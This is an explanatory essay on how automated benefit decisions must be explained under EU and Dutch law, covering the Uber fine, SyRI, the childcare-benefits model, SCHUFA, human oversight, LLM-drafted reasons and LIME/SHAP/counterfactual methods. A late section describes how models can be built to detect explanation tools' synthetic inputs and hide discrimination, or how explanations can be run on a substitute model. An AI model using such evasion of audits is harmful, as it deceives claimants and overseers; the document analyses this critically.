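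An agency could presumably still use a language model to put a faithful explanation into plainer words. But if a language model had assessed Ms K's claim, the agency couldn't meet its duty by sending her the model's own justification. It would need other evidence of what determined the output.

The AP follows the Court of Justice on secrecy. An organisation may limit an explanation to protect a genuine trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system, but it must identify a concrete interest or risk. It must still explain as much as it can, and tell the person why the explanation is limited and that she can complain to the AP and go to court. Benefit agencies are likely to rely on the risk of gaming more than on trade secrets, because they often use models to detect fraud. That risk is real for information that claimants can easily leave off a form, but it is a less convincing reason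 to withhold the role of a house move, which the agency can check in the population register.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the AP fined the taxi platform Uber €824,990,000 for breaching these rules by deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority CNIL, Uber suspended accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The AP found that no human had taken part in these decisions, which cost drivers their income from the platform.

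The available sources don't show whether Uber's fraud detection was a learned system. Deactivating an account when its rating falls below a fixed threshold would follow a written rule. The GDPR applies to both kinds of system.

Besides breaching the ban on automated decisions, Uber "violated the right to be informed", according to the decision as quoted in The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. It is unclear what information was missing. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) says in one place that Uber did not tell drivers enough about how the software made decisions, and in another that it did not make clear enough that it was using automated decision-making. The first failure would be a more interesting precedent for Ms K than the second. According to The Next Web, neither side had published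 the full text of the decision, so the fine gives agencies little guidance on how detailed their explanations must be.

Uber disputes the facts as well as the amount. It says it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. When the fine became public, Uber announced that it would appeal, as *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op* (Monterie, 2026) also reports. PPC Land writes that Uber has already appealed. It also gives the period involved as 2018 to 2022, while the other two reports give 2020 to 2022.

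The fine against Uber would not apply in the same way to a government agency. European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, but a benefits agency has no comparable turnover. Uber also ran the software and used it to make decisions about drivers, so the AP could act directly against the company that understood the system, rather than through a customer. The main finding was that software had made decisions alone. Uber could have avoided this by having staff review each case, without making the software easier to explain.

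Drivers have obtained more specific information by asking for it themselves. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on three judgments from April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms of Uber and its competitor Ola worked. For someone in Ms K's position, an individual request like this is probably more useful than a fine, because it can produce an explanation of her own case.

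### Article 86 of the AI Act

If the GDPR right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, an agency can avoid it by having an official genuinely consider the score. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, partly fills this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person makes the final decision.

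A person may invoke article 86 if such a decision has legal effects for her, or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She must send her request to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, not to the company that built it. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so Ms K's model would qualify.

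If an official had doubted Ms K's account of two months without payslips because of the score, the agency would have to tell her so under article 86. It's less certain that the agency would have to explain how her income and house move had produced the score, because "the role of the AI system" could mean only what the official did with the system's output. On this point, the wording of article 86 helps her less than the court's interpretation of the GDPR.

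Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for fully automated decisions the GDPR will usually remain the main source of that right. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules people wrote, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it despite the harm it caused.

The start date of article 86 is uncertain. The Act originally made it applicable from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027. According to *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026), those duties include a compulsory test before certain organisations start using such a system, and the AP has told these organisations to prepare for it now.

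It is unclear whether the amendment also delays article 86. The European Commission had proposed postponing the main rules in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and article 86 is in a different chapter. On that reading, Ms K could already use article 86. The agency would reply that the rule defining which systems are high-risk is in the postponed chapter, so article 86 has nothing to apply to yet. Both readings are plausible, so agencies will have an argument for refusing requests until a court or the Commission settles the matter.

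### The proposal to rewrite article 22

In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed changing article 22 of the GDPR from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would let a controller decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal apparently hasn't passed, and PPC Land still treated it as pending in August 2026.

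A May report published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal (2026), says experts thought some of the proposal's changes, including those to the safeguards for automated decisions, went too far for a simplification. Everyone consulted also stressed that the lack of a formal impact assessment made the proposal harder for parliament to judge. The AP considered the Commission's working document too general and superficial to replace one.

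For Ms K, the change might make less difference than the criticism suggests, because her agency would still need a statute authorising it to refuse claims by profiling. The greater risk is that a narrower article 22 could also reduce the number of people entitled to an explanation, even if article 15 stayed the same, because article 15(1)(h) defines the decisions it covers by referring to article 22.

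## Models that select or recommend while an official decides

Much of the law on explaining automated decisions stops applying once an official makes the decision. Suppose Ms K's agency changes its procedure so that a score of 0.60 sends the claim to an official, who asks for payslips, instead of leading to a refusal. Her payslips total 12,600 over six months. The official refuses the claim and writes that the payslips show an average monthly income of 2,100 and that the statute requires an average under 2,000.

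This statement is complete without mentioning the model, because the official reached the decision by applying the statute to the payslips. But Ms K's neighbour may also earn 2,100 a month. With a steady income and no recent house move, the neighbour scored 0.20 and got the benefit without a check. If the model sends too many people who have moved for checking, officials will find more of their mistakes than other people's, and nobody could see this from a single refusal.

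British data protection law has a similar gap. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that people subject to significant, solely automated decisions have had specific safeguards since February 2026, including rights to information and human intervention. These safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

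### SyRI

The best-known Dutch challenge to a selection system, the case against SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), succeeded without relying on the duty to give reasons. SyRI combined data from the tax authority, benefit agencies, municipalities and other public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. The legislation listed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, education and debts. A processing body replaced names with codes, ran the data through a risk model and restored the names of the people the model flagged. After further analysis, the participating agencies could receive a risk report on someone who seemed to deserve investigation.

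Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state over SyRI. They described it as large-scale data mining with self-learning models, while the state described it as a comparison of existing data. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew them. The District Court of The Hague therefore could not tell which description was right, and it remains unclear whether SyRI was a learned system.

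On 5 February 2020 the court held that the legislation breached article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into private life, because the system was too opaque and too hard to verify. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had analysed their data, so they had little chance to defend themselves.

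The duty to give reasons would have been a poor basis for this case. A risk report changed nobody's entitlement, so it wasn't a decision under the Awb, and officials could base any later decision on what investigators had found. Article 8 applied much earlier, when the state combined people's data, and required the state to justify combining it. Secrecy about the model therefore counted against the state, whereas a court applying the duty to give reasons might never have considered it.

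However, the judgment that ended SyRI didn't require anyone to find out why the system had flagged a particular person. It does give developers a reason to avoid models that a government can't defend in public. Ms K couldn't bring the same claim against an Australian federal agency, because Australia has no federal bill of rights.

### The childcare-benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority's benefits department used a learned risk model for childcare benefits, fitted to examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which it considered discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality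 data.

Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that the officials who checked these applications received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. An official who knows only that an application is suspect will probably keep looking until they find a problem. If officials had known that nationality had raised the score, they might at least have questioned the selection.

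Selection could have severe consequences because the authority applied the law so strictly. A missing document or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to reclaim a family's entire allowance for a year. Its letters could cite the missing document as the reason without mentioning the model.

The model was only part of the childcare-benefits affair. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents who used particular childcare agencies, and the Raad van State upheld the strict reading of the law until 2019. A better model would have changed which parents were harmed, but many would still have faced ruinous demands over minor errors.

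### SCHUFA and scores that settle the outcome

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people by comparing them statistically with others who had similar characteristics, so its scores probably came from a learned system. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

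The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision. The judgment provided a basis for *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the company that produced the score had to explain it.

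It is less clear when an official counts as drawing strongly on a score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reads *SCHUFA* as covering a score that the bank almost always follows. Suppose the officials at Ms K's agency refuse 97 of every 100 claims the model flags. They may be following the model, or they may have worked out from the claimants' payslips that those 97 earned too much.

A better test would include only flagged claimants whose payslips show an average under 2,000. If officials refuse most of these claims too, the score is determining the outcome, but if they pay most of them, it probably isn't. A court could use this test only if the agency had recorded the score, the evidence and what the official did with them.

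*SCHUFA* will therefore help people when an official merely approves a model's recommendation. It does much less for someone like Ms K if the model selects her for a check and the official then bases the decision only on the payslips.

### The AP's conditions for selection tools

The AP considered selection more directly in its October 2024 advice on the tax authority's tools. It treats the selection itself as a decision under article 22 of the GDPR, because "decision" has a wider meaning there than in the Awb. The test is whether the selection significantly affects the person.

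The Dutch data protection authority (AP) thinks that having to supply more information for a routine check does not normally affect a person significantly. An unannounced home visit could do so if software alone ordered it. So could being checked every year because of one earlier selection, or having an agency automatically pass the risk label to other authorities.

An agency may select people without a specific statute if it meets five conditions. It must investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check regularly for discrimination afterwards. Nothing significant may happen to the person until an official has meaningfully considered the case, and the selection must have no other significant automatic effects. The person must also be able to find out about the selection.

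The last condition would largely close the gap. If a selection prompted the agency to consider a decision, or to handle an application in a particular way, the AP says that the agency must in principle tell the person why it selected her, at the latest when it announces the decision. The AP derives this from the Awb's duty to give reasons and the right to a defence. Ms K's refusal would then need something like this:

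> We checked your claim because a model flagged it. You reported an irregular income and a house move, and past claimants who reported both were more likely to claim too much. We based the refusal on your payslips.

An agency could give a vaguer account to protect its fraud checks if legislation allowed this. But the AP knew of no Dutch legislation that had validly limited people's rights for this purpose. It considers the general power in the Dutch act that implements the GDPR invalid because it lets the agency itself set the limits on those rights.

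The AP also says that an agency can't use a selection rule whose criteria are hard to test, such as the weights in a neural network. Otherwise someone who suspected discrimination might have no effective way to prove it. This restriction would put strong pressure on developers, because it applies even to models that only choose whom to check. But the AP doesn't explain what would make a neural network testable. Without understanding a network's weights, an auditor can still compare the people it selects with those it doesn't, and the AP wants agencies to make such comparisons. A developer could argue that these comparisons are enough, though Ms K still wouldn't know why the network picked her.

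The advice doesn't bind courts, and parts of its legal basis seem weak. The AP cites the SyRI judgment for the view that the duty to give reasons extends to selecting people for spontaneous inspections, although the court decided that case under article 8.

The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt also objected that the five conditions are hard to derive from article 22 and that the AP overlooked the right to private life. Two state secretaries answered both objections in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2025), a record of parliamentary questions. They conceded that the conditions don't entirely fit article 22, since the conditions cover selections that the article doesn't ban. They agreed that any intrusion on private life needs a basis in law, but thought that the statute giving an agency its task could provide one. After SyRI, it's doubtful that a broadly worded task would always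 be enough.

### The tax authority's selection tools

In the same answers of 1 July 2025, the state secretaries said that, as far as they knew, agencies used automated selection only to decide whether to act, and nothing happened to people until an official had meaningfully considered their case. The tax authority had given the AP a less reassuring account in April.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter sent on 8 August, reports that the tax authority used more than 100 selection tools. For more than half of them, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis. In some cases no human was involved, or the tax authority didn't know whether one was. Selection without human involvement isn't always unlawful, because some selections have no significant effect on anyone.

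The letter doesn't distinguish learned systems from rule-based ones. Criteria based on general experience are presumably rules that staff wrote, which should be easy to justify if someone remembers why they exist. An authority that can't document its own rules will probably find it even harder to justify criteria learned from data.

The tax authority submitted a plan to test all the tools. In a letter of 23 February, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), called the plan a solid basis for improvement. The tax authority intends to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and correct any defects later. The AP warned that delays could lead to heavier enforcement.

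In November the AP published a wider assessment of data protection at the tax authority. It covered 2024 to mid-2026, according to the government's covering letter, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the authority failed on ten of the twelve points the AP examined. The authority could not show that its use of algorithms involved meaningful human intervention, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. A spokesperson for the authority said that getting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years.

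Officials may have worked carefully without recording it, so the AP's finding doesn't prove that they blindly followed the tools. But an agency that relies on human involvement to stay outside article 22 must be able to show that involvement.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

The state secretaries told parliament that the law hasn't settled what makes human involvement meaningful. They cited European guidelines under which the person must consider all the relevant data, do more than make a token gesture and have the authority to change the decision.

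The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) issued practical guidance in July 2025, introduced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance groups its questions for organisations under people, technology and design, process, and governance. An official who has too little time or a confusing screen may be unable to correct a bad recommendation, even if she has the formal authority to do so.

The 2024 advice requires the official to know more, including how the selection rule or algorithm works and how it influences the final decision. She must also check whether the assumption behind the selection holds for the person selected. For example, a tax authority might select first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes on their returns. The official must then find out whether the homeowner made one.

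On the Dutch data protection authority's reading, an official's involvement keeps a decision outside article 22 of the GDPR only if the official understands the model. If a vendor supplied the model, the agency will probably need the vendor to explain it, so this requirement could make developers explain their models where the duty to give reasons doesn't. The officials who checked childcare benefit applications could not have met the requirement, because nobody told them why the model had picked an application.

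In Ms K's case, the official would have to know that the combination of her two facts raised the score. The official could then ignore it if Ms K had only moved to the flat next door. But Ms K may never receive this explanation unless another rule, such as the AP's condition on disclosing selections, entitles her to it.

### Do officials depart from the advice?

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made a hypothetical decision about renewing teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that contradicted it.

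In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert. The second, with 904 participants, produced the same result, but its participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. In the third, 1,345 civil servants also didn't defer more to the algorithm, and the researchers found no sign that stereotypes affected how they used the advice.

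This is some evidence against the idea that people trust a prediction more because a computer made it. It doesn't show that officials usually resist bad advice, because they might defer too much to both algorithms and human experts. The third experiment also took place shortly after the childcare-benefits affair, which may have made Dutch civil servants unusually alert to discrimination.

In a larger experiment, however, human oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, studied 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. The participants worked outside government, but an official who sees one recommendation at a time would also have trouble noticing a pattern across many cases.

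People seem to do better when they can see the evidence behind a score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a learned model that helped American child welfare workers decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the allegations and other records.

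This suggests that the official should read Ms K's payslips before seeing the score. That safeguard would take little effort and would work even if nobody could explain the model.

### Reasons drafted by generative AI

A language model can also write the official's reasons. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google cloud service in disputes about unemployment benefits. The tool reads hearing transcripts and evidence, recommends an outcome and supplies its own analysis. A human referee then signs or revises the ruling. The department hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee probably could not check a disputed case properly in that time.

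Pasquale objects that such a system produces reasons without a responsible person having done the reasoning. Pasquale also rejects the comparison between the model and a law clerk who drafts a ruling for a judge, arguing that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text. That part of the argument depends on a disputed view of what language models do, and it becomes less persuasive as they get better at legal analysis.

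His other argument applies however well the model reasons. Some statutes require the decision-maker to consider a case personally. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to consider people's representations before deciding whether to protect a site sacred to Aboriginal women, but he relied on a summary. Justice Kiefel held that he had considered "someone else's view of them" and not the representations. Assistants could help him establish the facts and arguments, but he had to evaluate them himself.

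A benefits official who reads only a language model's summary of Ms K's file has a similar problem, depending on what the governing statute requires. *Tickner* concerned one minister's duty, and a court might ask less of an official who handles thousands of routine claims. Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes cases, as long as people can appeal to a person. He also acknowledges that it may be very hard to establish afterwards whether someone actually considered the losing side's arguments.

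Pressure to use these tools is likely to grow. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. This gives those bodies a reason to use the same technology to keep up. Boughey also mentions worries about "cognitive surrender" among students, who may fail to learn to research, write and think critically if a model does their assignments. An official who only approves drafts could lose those skills too, and would then be worse at spotting a bad draft.

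Tasmania's Parole Board relied on case law invented by AI when it set parole conditions, according to the Greens politician O'Connor (2026) in *Need For Transparent, Effective Guardrails to Ensure Justice is Not Denied*. The conditions restricted Susan Neill-Fraser, who was on parole after a murder conviction, from telling the media that she was innocent. Banks (2026) recounts in *AI injustice* that the problem emerged when she challenged the restriction in the Supreme Court. Invented cases are easy to discover because a lawyer can look them up, but a plausible paragraph about evidence that played no part in the decision would be much harder to catch.

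There is still a reasonable case for letting someone else write the first draft. The South African lawyer Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an arbitrator's award as a trainee in 1999. The arbitrator had told Milo his view of the dispute and how to write the award, and later changed the draft substantially. The losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed to an assistant, whose work could include a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. Benefit claimants haven't agreed to anything similar, but the case is a useful example because the arbitrator formed a view before the assistant wrote it up.

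Quebec's courts set stricter limits in guidelines they adopted after a judge's AI-written decision cited fake cases. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written (Lee 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*), but not to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons.

A benefits agency could adopt a version of this without making officials write every letter themselves. The official handling Ms K's claim would first record her income of 12,600 over six months, the monthly average of 2,100, the limit of 2,000 and the decision to refuse the claim. A language model would then turn that note into a clear letter, which the official could check against the note in a minute or two. The letter could be faithful to the official's reasoning because that reasoning existed before the draft.

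If the model instead reads the file and proposes both the refusal and the reasons, the official's actual path of reasoning may be to read a persuasive draft and agree with it. The draft may cite the payslips even if something else in the file produced the recommendation.

A court could tell these two procedures apart only if the agency kept the official's note, the material given to the model, the model's draft and any changes the official made. A vendor can build software that saves these records without knowing how the language model works internally, so an agency could reasonably require such software in the contract.

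## What explanation methods show about a learned model

Saved notes and drafts can show what an official did with a model's output, but not how the model produced it. To find that out, a developer can build a model simple enough to read, or apply an explanation method to a more complex one. Three common methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, vary the model's inputs and compare the outputs, so they work on any model without access to its internal workings.

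They can still give different accounts of the same score, as Ms K's original refusal shows. The model that scored her was:

score = 0.20 + 0.10A + 0.10B + 0.30AB

Here A stands for an uneven income and B for a house move. A claimant with neither scores 0.20, a claimant with only one scores 0.30, and a claimant with both, like Ms K, scores 0.70, above the cut-off of 0.60.

### Models simple enough to read

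A readable model, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms, doesn't need a separate explanation. Anyone with the model and Ms K's two facts can repeat the calculation that produced her score, so the calculation itself is a faithful explanation of the score.

A model quickly becomes unreadable when its inputs interact, since even 20 inputs form 190 pairs. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) points out that even models that specialists class as interpretable can be too complex for lay people.

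### LIME

LIME builds a small, readable model that approximates a larger one for cases close to one person's. It needs the large model, the person's facts and a definition of which other people count as similar to her. The software creates variations on her case, runs the large model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to her case. The output is one number per fact, which is supposed to show how much that fact raised or lowered the score.

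The simple formula usually just adds up separate contributions, so it has no place for the extra 0.30 that Ms K gets for having both facts. If LIME gives all four kinds of claimant equal weight, the best fit is:

0.125 + 0.25A + 0.25B

This puts Ms K at 0.625 instead of 0.70. If LIME ignores claimants who differ from her in both facts, the best fit is:

−0.10 + 0.40A + 0.40B

That formula matches the model's output for Ms K exactly, but gives −0.10 instead of 0.20 for a claimant with neither fact. Each of her facts therefore contributes 0.25 or 0.40, depending on which claimants are treated as similar to her. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) identifies this dependence as one reason LIME's explanations can be unstable.

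With more inputs, LIME can't try every variation, so it draws a random sample, and a second run can give a different answer. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with SHAP on models that use people's ages, sometimes sorted into bands. LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Sorting the ages into bands changed LIME's ranking of factors less than rerunning LIME did. An agency could make the answer repeatable by always using the same random sample, but a different sample could still give a different answer.

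### SHAP

SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the facts about a person, and the gain is the difference between her score and the score of some baseline. SHAP starts from the baseline, switches the person's facts on one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. Because the order matters, it averages over all possible orders. The contribution of fact i is:

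φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, d is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set of facts S that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when the facts in S have the person's own values and the rest have baseline values. With two facts, both weights are ½.

Suppose the baseline is a claimant with a steady income and no move, who scores 0.20. The contribution of Ms K's income is:

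½ × (0.30 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.25

The move also gets 0.25, and the two add up to 0.50, the whole difference between 0.70 and 0.20.

Now suppose the baseline is a claimant with an uneven income and no move, who scores 0.30. Ms K's income is the same as the baseline's, so the method assigns 0 to her income and the whole 0.40 difference between the two scores to her move.

Developers often use the average over many people as the baseline. If half of claimants have uneven incomes, one in ten has moved, and the two facts are independent, the average score is 0.275. Uneven income gets a credit of about 0.13 and the move about 0.29. The move gets more than twice as much credit because fewer claimants have moved, even though the formula treats the two facts identically.

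*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the method that differ only in how they fill in missing facts. The versions fall into families whose members broadly agree, but the version that sets missing facts to zero did not agree with those that draw on real data. An exact calculation for d inputs has to consider 2^d sets of facts, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs, so the software often has to estimate.

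### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to someone's facts that would have changed the outcome. The method uses the model, the person's facts and a measure of similarity to search for the most similar imaginary person who would have got a different result. For Ms K, either a steady income or no move would have lowered her score to 0.30, and the two changes are equally small.

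These statements are easy to produce and understand, and they are true of the model. But many of them are true at once, and the agency chooses which to give. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that this choice matters most when someone wants to challenge a decision, because the decision-maker has an interest in picking a statement that won't help the challenge. If the agency told Ms K only about her income, she wouldn't learn that the move had counted against her.

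Checking every suspect characteristic is also hard, because characteristics can affect a decision in combination. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant who would still have failed as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but would have succeeded as a white man. Testing one characteristic at a time would miss this. Ten suspect characteristics give 1,023 combinations to test, even if each has only one alternative value.

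Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. If a bank has recorded someone's debts wrongly, a counterfactual about her debts might alert her, but one about her job would not. The bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people question the model themselves, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. They would limit the number of questions, because the answers can reveal private information or let someone reconstruct the model. Four questions would be enough to recover Ms K's entire formula. Reconstructing a large model would take far more, but a vendor would probably still want a limit.

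*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a related method, LORE, which gives a rule that accounts for the decision and others that would have led to a different one. For Ms K, the main rule would be "if income varied and the claimant moved, refuse". This rule shows the combined effect of the two factors, which the numbers from LIME and SHAP do not show.

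The table sets out the different accounts of Ms K's score.

| Account | Uneven income | House move |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weight on all four kinds of claimant | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME, ignoring claimants who differ from her in both facts | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| SHAP, against steady income and no move | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SHAP, against uneven income and no move | 0 | 0.40 |
| SHAP, against the average claimant | 0.13 | 0.29 |
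| Counterfactual | Without it: 0.30, claim paid | Without it: 0.30, claim paid |

None of the rows contains a mistake. But an agency that wanted to play down the house move could compare Ms K with someone who had moved and had a steady income. SHAP would then assign 0.40 to income and 0 to the move. A contribution therefore means little unless the agency also says what it compared her with. The two counterfactuals together seem most useful to Ms K, because they refer to the outcome she cares about.

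### Limits that better software can't remove

A feature with a SHAP value of zero can still matter to the decision, though people tend to read zero as "this didn't matter". In Ms K's case, the value in the row for income is 0, but she would have got the benefit with a steady income.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers SHAP and other methods whose contributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline, and which treat inputs separately whenever the model does. For a numerical input such as income, and a type of model about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, the proof constructs two models in which income has the same SHAP value for the same person. A slightly higher income raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other. Someone who sees only the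 SHAP value can't tell which model it came from, and in the worst case can do no better than guess.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments on five datasets of ordinary records and three of images, with ten neural networks for each. They tested whether someone could tell from an explanation if increasing an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME sometimes did much better on the ordinary records, but nobody could have predicted when.

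Running the model on changed inputs is more reliable. For a model with ten inputs and an output that doesn't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, without false alarms. An agency with its own copy of the model could probably do that quickly, but it would be harder if the vendor charged for each run.

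When inputs carry overlapping information, such as a person's income and her debt-to-income ratio, a fitting procedure can rely on either, and chance may decide which. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can at once be faithful to each fitted model, stay the same when the developer refits the model, and avoid ties. In their lending example, income ranks as the most important factor in about half of 20 refitted models and the debt ratio in the other half. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

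They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 refitted models and reporting overlapping inputs as tied. This is a good way to learn what the data support, but it explains a refusal poorly because only one model scored Ms K, and an average over other models may not be faithful to it. A ranking that changes after refitting can still have been accurate for the model the agency used.

### Explanations of the wrong model

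All of this assumes that the explanation software analysed the model that made the decision. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how a developer with a biased model could run the software on a fairer substitute instead. The explanation would accurately describe the substitute, but the claimant would learn nothing from it about the real model.

Developers can also deceive in subtler ways than swapping one model for another. LIME and some versions of SHAP run the model on made-up people, some of them implausible, such as a newborn with thirty years of work history. A developer could build a model that recognises such cases and scores them without discriminating, but still discriminates against real claimants. This risk is well known. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites earlier papers on fooling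 LIME and SHAP and on manipulating counterfactuals.

Even if vendors don't do this routinely, a claimant who receives only the explanation can't rule it out, and neither can an agency that gets both the score and the explanation from the vendor. The agency would be safer if it ran the explanation software itself on the system it actually uses and compared the results with real claimants' scores. *Fairness of Explanations* goes further and suggests inspecting the model's internals or choosing a model that needs no separate explanation.

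Explanations can also be worse for some groups without anyone intending it. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six methods on many combinations of datasets, models and quality measures. SHAP's quality differed significantly between men and women in 59% of the combinations, and LIME's in 57%. An agency that checks only whether its explanations are accurate on average could miss such differences.

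### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

Suppose Ms K gets a faithful explanation and objects that moving house has nothing to do with honesty. The model gave her 0.70 and would have given 0.30 to an otherwise identical claimant who hadn't moved. If she is right, at least one of those scores is wrong, but it could be the other claimant's.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that this problem is general. When LIME or a counterfactual conflicts with common sense, it reveals that the model goes wrong somewhere near the person, not that it was wrong about her. They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards:

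- The agency had a fact wrong, and correcting it changes the result. Ms K's "move" might have been a corrected flat number.
- The model ignored evidence that settles the matter. Ms K's payslips show an average income of 1,850.
- Other models with equally good support give a different result. If half of them would have paid her, the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice.

Ms K can supply the first two herself once she knows which facts the agency used, even if she doesn't know how the model combined them. The third requires someone, usually the developer, to fit more models to the old claims.

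User studies aren't encouraging either. State and colleagues showed legal experts on the GDPR explanations of a loan refusal by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each expert saw some combination of SHAP charts, counterfactuals and rules. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers also conducted six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. The group was small and hand-picked, but bank customers are unlikely to understand such explanations better than specialists in the relevant law.

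*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that counterfactuals reduced people's overall understanding of what was on the screen, even though they are supposed to be easy to understand. Rewriting an explanation in plain words doesn't necessarily help. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), an evaluator had to predict how a forecasting model's output would change when its inputs changed. The evaluator was right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% of the time with a language model's written explanation as well, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

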